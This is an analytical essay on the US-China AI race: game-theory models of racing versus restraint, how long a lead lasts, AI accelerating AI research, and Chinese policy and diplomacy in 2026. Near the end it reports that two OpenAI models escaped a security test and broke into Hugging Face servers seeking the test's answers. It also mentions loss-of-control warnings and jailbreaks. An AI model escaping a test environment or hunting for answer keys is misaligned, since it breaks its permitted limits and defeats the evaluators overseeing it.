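Many people who accept that AGI is dangerous want to race anyway, because stopping alone would let the other side win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes a strong version of this argument from the commentator Hunter Ash. A country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve as a threat. Ash argues that building AGI is the same act as using it, so the loser never gets to retaliate.

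Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the argument as a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the US gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the US whatever China does, so it is the dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to China, so both race and each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if neither had raced.

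They then revise the payoffs three times. The table gives the payoff to one country, and the other country faces the same numbers.

| Outcome | Original | Racing is riskier | Winning is worth less | Cooperation is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first revision cuts the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Racing is still the dominant strategy, since it yields 4 rather than 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other side races. Both sides therefore still have reason to race, but the result is worse for them than before.

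The dominance disappears only if one of those two comparisons changes. Either racing alone must be worth no more than mutual restraint, or racing together must be worth no more than holding back alone. With the original numbers, the payoff for racing alone would have to drop from 4 to 3, or the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 0.

Their next revision lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner would get a decisive strategic advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. Racing ties with restraint if the rival holds back and beats it, 1 to 0, if the rival races, so a government that sees even a 1 percent chance of the rival racing should still race.

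Raising the value of mutual restraint to 5 makes restraint the best reply to restraint, while racing remains the best reply to racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint yields 5q on average and racing yields 3q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one third. But that threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only their order matters. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1, which keeps the order the same, q would have to exceed about 91 percent.

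Their reason for the increase is also unconvincing. They point to the benefits of cooperation and perhaps deterrence, including agreements with inspections and penalties. Such an agreement would be valuable, but the game is supposed to help explain whether the countries can reach one. Penalties would mainly lower a different payoff, the one for racing alone.

A better way to reach the same result is to count the danger whenever either country races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the extra risk only when both countries race, but an AI that escapes human control would be a disaster for everyone even if only one country had been racing. Suppose each country loses c whenever either one races. On the original payoffs, racing alone is then worth 4 − c, which is less than 3 when c is greater than 1.

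*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. Each has an even chance if they go at the same speed. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is less than half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the shared risk lowers it by c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20, so restraint can be stable only if c is more than 20.

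Against a rival that is already accelerating, c drops out, because both countries bear it whatever the other one does. The gain is still there, so accelerating is the best reply however terrible the risk. (This would change if two racers were sufficiently more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues leave for later work.)

They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint can then last if AGI is probably far off, each side punishes cheating by accelerating permanently, and both earn more in the meantime if both go carefully than if both accelerate. The last condition is doubtful because better models bring in customers, so the commercial race could undermine an agreement about AGI.

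Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both hold, they argue, a race also raises the danger of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They too call the result a trust dilemma.

Ash said the risk of catastrophe would have to be "well north of 50%" for racing to stop being attractive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simple model in which winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, a catastrophe is worth −D, and the winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability p. Racing alone then has an expected value of (1 − p)W − pD, compared with zero if nobody races, so it stops being attractive when p is greater than W / (W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as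 winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. The post concludes that an agreement is feasible once p passes the threshold.

Feasible is a weak word here, as the post partly acknowledges by calling verification and assurance the hard part. In the same model, a country does better by holding back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is above (1 − p)W / pD. When a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and p is 10 percent, this threshold is 100 percent, so any doubt about the rival is enough to restart the race. At a 20 percent risk, the country needs to be only 44 percent sure. A greater danger makes the trust problem much easier, but a country always has a reason to race if its rival is certain to race.

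Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they think no actor is. They could have addressed this case using their own doubts about whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. All four versions of their matrix give 0 to a country that holds back while its rival races, which builds in the claim that not racing means falling behind. If the winner can't dominate the loser, 0 is too low. A country that invests heavily without racing and gets to AGI six months late may keep most of what it wanted. If that outcome is worth 1.5, then with the payoffs after their second revision, restraint does as well as racing if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races (1.5 against 1). This result assumes that two racers are more dangerous than one and that a close second place is worth having.

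## Whether a small lead makes an all-out race unnecessary

How much a country loses by coming second depends on how far behind it is. The gap is currently four to eight months, and opponents of an all-out race often treat this as a reason to relax. But they draw three different conclusions from it, which are easily confused. Some say the United States is far enough ahead to be careful. Others say nobody can keep a lead in AI for long, so a lead isn't worth pursuing. And some say that being a few months behind is good enough, which is the claim that matters most outside the United States.

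The view that the American lead leaves room for caution is hard to reconcile with the view that it can't last. Caution uses up some of the lead, so if the lead will disappear within months whatever American companies do, they have little time to spare. About the only way to hold both views is to say that the American lead in chips will last even though any particular model's lead won't.

### Spending a lead on caution

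In January 2025, Dario Amodei hoped the United States could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. By September 2026, he wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its own successors. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He also thinks companies could slow down together without giving up the American lead.

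A lead of four to eight months is too short to allow a delay of one or two years unless China slows down too. If Chinese laboratories kept up their present pace, they would be ahead well before the delay ended. Amodei wants an eventual agreement with China, but he admits that it may be much harder than the earlier steps of his plan.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would cost perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that slowed progress by 2 percent, American companies would lose about a week a year.

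People who favour racing conclude from the same small gap that the United States can't safely ease off at all. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Donald Trump's view that everything depends on who wins. If the winner would dominate everyone else, a six-month lead is dangerously small. The size of the gap can't settle this argument, because the two sides disagree about what would happen if it closed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never explains how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination.

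### How a lead wears away

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the most careful case that a lead isn't worth pursuing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against governments that drop safety rules to go faster. Abiri points out that they need a "durable lead assumption", that a temporary burst of speed can produce a gap rivals can't quickly close. Supporters of this assumption usually cite the enormous cost of data centres, export controls on chips, and the difficulty customers have in switching suppliers.

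Abiri counters them with the record of 2024. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet between January 2024 and February 2025 the best American model's lead on the Arena voting site fell from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent. On MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

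This is weaker evidence than it looks. Percentages of Arena ratings mean very little, and the best models were already close to the maximum MMLU score, which left little room for a gap. Measured in months, the Chinese lag has never disappeared, because by the time Chinese laboratories matched one American advance, the Americans had made another. The United States has had to keep advancing to hold its lead, and it has done so since 2023. Abiri is right that one burst of speed won't create a lasting gap, but a country willing to sustain the effort may still be able to stay in front.

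A follower can catch up partly because so much of the work is public. Abiri reports that developers released about two thirds of 2023's foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) as open source. Training is also quickly becoming more efficient. A model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train in 2020 and about $450,000 in 2022, so a developer willing to wait two years could save nine tenths of the money. But the leader gets the same savings and can spend them on a better model, so falling costs alone don't bring the follower closer to the frontier.

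Knowledge also moves with people. A confidentiality agreement can stop an engineer from taking documents to a new employer, but not from remembering which approaches failed. Abiri notes that AI staff change jobs often and that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had undergraduate degrees from Chinese universities. That figure describes where they studied, not where they work, and any who work in the United States add to the American lead.

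Theft is the fastest way to close the lead, because a finished model is a file that can be copied. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked, and other developers soon built a family of models on them. The same year, an intruder at OpenAI obtained internal details of its AI development. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and a fellow at the Asia Society, mentions two more recent cases, reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos and an accidental leak of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. None of these is the theft that Aschenbrenner feared, in which a rival state steals the weights of the best closed model. That would erase the lead in a day, at least until the victim finished its next model, though the thief would still need the chips to run the stolen one.

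### The dispute over covert distillation

The role of distillation is harder to judge, because nobody outside the companies knows how much it has helped the Chinese laboratories. Anthropic has accused three of them of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges.

Graylin doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress. He says researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. He also thinks the accusations of copying are lopsided. He says most laboratories distill one another's models, but a Chinese company has to do it by sending questions to an American company's servers, where the owner can see them, while an American company can download an open Chinese model and study it unobserved. His example is Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, which presented a model as its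 own that turned out to be built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The Cursor case is embarrassing but not quite comparable, because Moonshot published those weights for other people to build on, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts. The publication figures show that Chinese researchers can make the advances, but not that they made them unaided.

If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens (a guess), 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.16 percent of the 20 trillion in a realistic training run. The copied material therefore can't be the bulk of what these models learned. It could still be unusually valuable, since a worked solution to a hard programming problem teaches a model far more than an ordinary web page of the same length. Chinese laboratories may well be very good and also have saved some months by copying, but I wouldn't put much weight on any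 public estimate of how many.

 

If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation, the American lead is easier to keep than Abiri thinks, because companies can detect and block much of the copying, and a model trained to imitate another is unlikely to overtake it. An American slowdown would also slow China down, as Amodei's plan requires. If Graylin is right that Chinese laboratories do original work, blocking the copying won't achieve much, and those laboratories would keep advancing while the Americans paused. That would remove one of the better reasons for thinking that the United States can safely slow down, although Graylin himself opposes the race.

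### Whether close behind is good enough

The case for settling for slightly older models rests on a theory about how technology makes countries powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by adopting general-purpose technologies widely, rather than by inventing them and keeping the profits, as the usual view holds. These technologies, such as electricity or computing, are useful in almost every industry, but their spread takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but it was the United States that overtook Britain, which Ding attributes to how widely American industry adopted machine tools.

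Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, apply Ding's theory to AI. They accept that a few milliseconds may be decisive in some military uses. But they argue that in manufacturing, logistics, health care and finance, a model close to the frontier can greatly raise productivity if firms use it widely and build it into their work. They think China understands this better. It installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, while only 40 percent of American and European firms have brought AI into their work.

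Robots and ports show that China is good at automating industry, but a robot arm can work without a frontier language model. Ding himself has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. In any case, a country deciding whether to match the leaders needs to know whether a model from six months ago would hold it back, not which country is better at spreading technology.

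Factors other than the size of its lead often limit what a country gains from AI. Graylin cites reports that American planners prepared the 2026 operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, because approving a model for classified military work can take more than a year. If the reports are right, the US military was using a model further behind the frontier than Chinese models are by any recent estimate. Faster approval would then have helped it more than another few months of lead.

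Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, thinks this is too complacent. His strongest argument is that criminals and hostile states will have nearly the best AI, through stolen models, open models, or jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), so a country that defends itself with something weaker would be unacceptably vulnerable. He thinks government offices could also be overwhelmed by AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings, and that companies with inferior AI could lose out to foreign rivals. High-speed traders already spend heavily to save microseconds, and he expects more of the economy to work that way.

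The cyber tests support him on security, since Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by much more at breaking into computers than in general ability. A defender who searches for weaknesses with K3 will probably miss some that an attacker with a better model would find. A criminal who has to rely on K3 will miss them too, so the danger comes from attackers with access to the best models, which means hostile states and people who steal or jailbreak those models.

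Leicht's comparison with traders seems less convincing for most of the economy. A hospital needs a model that reads scans accurately, and its patients are no worse off if a hospital abroad has a better one. But a bank's security team is worse off when its attackers improve. A model that is a few months behind is therefore good enough for the hospital but may not be for the bank. Even where a lag matters, Leicht doesn't recommend that middle powers try to match the United States and China. He thinks they will waste their money if they try to build their own frontier models, and should buy access to other people's instead.

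### What six months is worth

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a model that is *L* months behind is weaker by a factor of 2^(L/d). The table gives this factor for lags in the recent range.

| Capability doubles every | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
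| 4 months | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 month | 16 | 64 | 256 |

The middle rows are realistic for at least one measure. The length of task that AI can reliably complete alone used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At the old rate, a six-month lead meant handling tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower could. At the new rate, the same six-month lead means tasks 2.8 times as long. The bottom row is hypothetical, since doubling every month would mean improving about 4,000-fold in a year.

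The relative gap between two countries doesn't grow if both improve at the same steady rate, however fast. If both countries' AI capabilities double every three months and one country is six months behind, it is weaker by a factor of four both this year and next. The factor grows only if progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, or if the leader speeds up more than the follower. Suppose the United States starts ahead by a factor of four and doubles every three months, while China doubles every six. After a year the factor is 16, and China needs two more years at its own pace to reach the level the United States has already reached.

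Faster progress could also shorten the lag. If everything went twice as fast in both countries, including the copying, a six-month lag would become a three-month one, and the leader would still be ahead by the same factor. So whether a small lead could turn into a big one depends on whether AI is speeding up AI research and whether the leader can keep the benefit to itself.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

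In September 2026, just after its chief executive called for a slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of it.

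The method is open to question because Anthropic used its own model to assess its own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, messages and documents and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. The rise since February is more informative than the exact figure, provided the raters applied the same standard to both months.

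How much Claude speeds up research depends on how long the remaining work takes, as well as on the share Claude does. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before, and research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Help with the rest would raise that figure, and time spent checking Claude's work would lower it.

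METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the speed directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, its staff examined internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Doubling the pace halves the doubling time, which squares the factor in the table, so a gap of 1.4 becomes 2 and a gap of 2 becomes 4.

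The estimate is shaky, however. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that a leader can block at least some of the ways rivals catch up.

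Researchers' own impressions are somewhat lower. In a survey METR (2026) released in May, technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated a larger gain from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Contributors there were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and all of Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

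Writing code faster helps only if someone chooses the right experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight research problems. The AI model under test planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them, with a limit of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard. A model that takes 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 has a compute multiplier of two.

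Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the new rate, the leader's multiplier would be four times that of a rival six months behind. The doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 11.5.

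Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores in the same experiments, ignoring how quickly each model got there, and found that performance had doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. On that measure, a six-month lag is a factor of only 1.3, which is much less alarming. Both results can be true, because reaching the expert's score in half the time may add little to the final score if further improvements are hard to find. The final score matters more to someone who just wants a good result, though a laboratory trying to get the most from its chips would care more about the compute multiplier.

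Some researchers, including Ege Erdil, doubt that any of this leads to an intelligence explosion. Erdil has long argued that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need chips. A thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

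*TasteVal* partly answers Erdil, since choosing better experiments is a substitute for having more chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and each experiment ran on a single chip. Deciding what to try in a training run that occupies ten thousand chips for weeks is a different job, with far fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

At the other extreme, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration METR found keeps compounding. Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes it seriously, partly because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. METR's evidence covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers, so it is a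 much better guide to what has happened than to how long the acceleration will last.

### If progress keeps accelerating

When AI progress speeds up, a pause of the same length gives up more of a country's advantage, but the country can still pause and stay ahead. With a six-month lead and capability doubling every three months, a two-month pause would cut the American advantage from a factor of 4 to about 2.5. If capability doubled every month, the same pause would cut it from 64 to 16. The United States would still be ahead in both cases because the pause is shorter than the lead. Supporters of racing would object to losing so much of the advantage, but two months of safety work would also be more valuable, since the next models would be so much more powerful than the ones researchers understood.

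The claim that a temporary lead isn't worth pursuing is easier to dispute. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, and a 64-fold advantage might bring them in months. The leader would still have to turn that advantage into a lasting gain. Graylin argues that unless the United States were willing to launch an all-out strike with untested systems, its advantage could disappear within weeks or months, and that China could retaliate in any case. Better AI might design an interceptor in an afternoon, but factories would take longer to build thousands of them.

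If Erdil is right that a shortage of chips will limit AI progress, the US lead will last longer, because the United States has far more compute than China and the shortage would slow China more. But the lead will also be less valuable, because the shortage would keep either country from suddenly pulling away.

Acceleration helps some uses and hurts others in a country that relies on other people's models. The hospital does better, because six-month-old models are improving faster too. The bank does worse, because its most capable attackers are further ahead of it. The lag itself could also grow if the leading companies kept their best systems for their own research, because a model that nobody outside can use is very hard to distill. On the 2026 measurements, a six-month lag is a factor of between 1.3 and 4. That is enough to worry a network defender, but far less than the 20 or 30 years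 of technology that separated the two armies in the Gulf War.

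## Whether China is racing, and whether the two can agree limits

China's government, its many companies and its scientists don't all want the same thing, though many people in Washington assume that China is racing to AGI. The assumption matters because the case for racing is strongest if the rival is certain to race.

### What the Chinese state has planned

The State Council's 2017 plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, which sounds like a race, but later plans sound much less like one. The AI+ Initiative, China's fullest statement of its national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The initiative follows the model of Internet+, a 2015 programme for bringing the internet into every industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic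 change. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" without committing to any of them. China's top economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which people don't usually describe as races that one country won.

Translation adds some doubt about what Chinese officials mean by AGI. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it may mean what a Californian engineer would call AGI, or just a chatbot that is good at many things.

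The absence of a goal from a government's published plan is fairly weak evidence that the government isn't pursuing it. If Chinese leaders had decided to seek a decisive strategic advantage, they would be unlikely to announce it in a document about factories and hospitals. Their actions are more informative, and Transformer finds no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. A secret project on that scale would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them, and people would probably notice. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence against a race, because the United States hasn't centralised its compute either, and its companies are widely said to be racing.

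The emphasis on adoption seems real. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the theory behind it, that models tailored to particular commercial jobs will pay off sooner than frontier models and the revenue can support better models later. China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, more than five times the American number. It is unclear whether China is ahead in using AI more generally. In one 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. But Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States.

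Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which fits its published plans and scattered compute. Beijing could still be trying to catch up, since ABC News reports that Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance. A country can work hard to match the leader without making first place its top priority.

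### What the companies and scientists want

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. Several chief executives, including those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), have said they are pursuing AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they are working towards the first step of an intelligence explosion without expecting one to follow.

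Chinese companies are also releasing models very quickly. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all released or previewed a leading model between April and August 2026, and Z.ai did so twice. This pace is better evidence of companies trying to beat each other in a crowded market than of a national project. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, and most of their makers must be worried about survival.

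This may not reassure an American who fears losing a race to AGI, because the rival in that race could be a company. If Zhipu built AGI to make money, the Chinese government could presumably take control of it afterwards. The better reason to doubt that China is racing is that its AI companies have far less to spend than their American rivals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, thinks shortages and official priorities have pushed the Chinese companies to compete instead on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

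Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that the American route leads to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, doubts that ever larger language models will get there. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argue that true AGI will need a body that can act on the physical world. If they are right, America's advantage in data centres matters less than it seems to, and China may benefit more from its robots.

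Yao is also among the scientists who want limits. He co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. His co-authors included two other prominent figures at Tsinghua University, Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin. Zhang later put the American lead at only two or three months, so a scientist can evidently believe that China is catching up fast and still worry about where both countries are going.

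### Superintelligence in official publications

Official publications have started to discuss superintelligence too. In January 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, published "Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence" (彭 and 曾, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, 2026), a conversation between a staff commentator and the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi. According to Thorbecke, a government safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

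In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers. 钟言's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, treated this as proof that loss of control is a real risk. It blamed America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety. But it also argued against refusing to develop or use AI, and recommended faster regulation alongside development.

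The strongest statement came on 16 November in *Qiushi* itself, which published 青原's (Qing Yuan's) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

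The warning is only one sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the essay gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries. Some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Still, someone in the party thought the possibility of human extinction fit to print in its main theoretical journal. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has a reason to fear one. On Aschenbrenner's reasoning, it also has a reason to want to get there first, though the essay expresses only the fear.

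### Whether race talk makes itself true

Critics of race talk argue that it could create the race it describes. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how this could happen. American executives tell Congress that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, and Chinese leaders hear them. If those leaders believe it, they must either do whatever it takes to catch up or stop the Americans from getting there, perhaps by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. Americans then take either response as proof that they were right, and tighten the controls. This could happen even if China did not intend to race at the start.

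The effect of American actions on China is easier to show than the effect of American words. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Beijing limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chip-makers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for China's semiconductor industry. By November 2026, Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy with a licence. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China building its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Since Chinese companies are short of compute but are passing up a better chip, they or their government have presumably decided not to depend on a supplier that might cut them off.

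China wanted its own chips before the American controls of 2022. The 2024 fund was the third round of state investment in ten years, and the first two came before the controls. The 2017 plan already listed high-end chips among the things China lacked. The controls made self-sufficiency more urgent, though nobody can say by how much. American fears of losing an AI race date from the publication of that same plan, so the sequence didn't begin in Washington.

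The evidence that talk alone has changed Chinese plans is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its action plan. One Chinese participant remarked that the plan's first sentence, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, although it describes what one would expect.

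A more serious sign came in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, which was rare. Thorbecke writes that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The suspicion isn't surprising, since American officials had spent four years saying they wanted as large a lead as possible, and Amodei had argued for tighter chip controls on China. Race talk may do most of its harm by making a sincere offer to slow down look like a trick.

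The strongest version of the claim, that American race talk will persuade China to race to AGI, has not come true so far. Aschenbrenner's essay and the congressional commission's Manhattan Project proposal both appeared in 2024, so Chinese planners had more than a year to react before the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The plan mentioned general AI in one cautious phrase. Race language has reached China, though. Zhou Li's September commentary, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), describes an escalating "model race" and countries competing fiercely for the high ground. Race talk and controls have probably made China more self-reliant and less trusting, which makes an agreement harder to reach, but they haven't yet produced a visible Chinese bid for superintelligence.

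### From the spring talks to Shenzhen

In spring 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. He was an unlikely choice because he had just criticised calls for international regulation, writing that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. The White House was also accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue.

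The September calls for a slowdown came less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Trump responded that reining in AI took only a smart president, and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Both governments had rejected a slowdown before they met, Trump because he wanted to keep the American lead and Beijing because it suspected that this was what the Americans wanted.

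The Washington summit produced arrangements for communication and very little else. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The White House said both sides had agreed to call all AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, so official mentions of superintelligence in documents written after September may not be a reliable sign of what governments believe. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where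 it is", while Xi said that AI must stay under human control.

Bessent was more specific on 10 November, when he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

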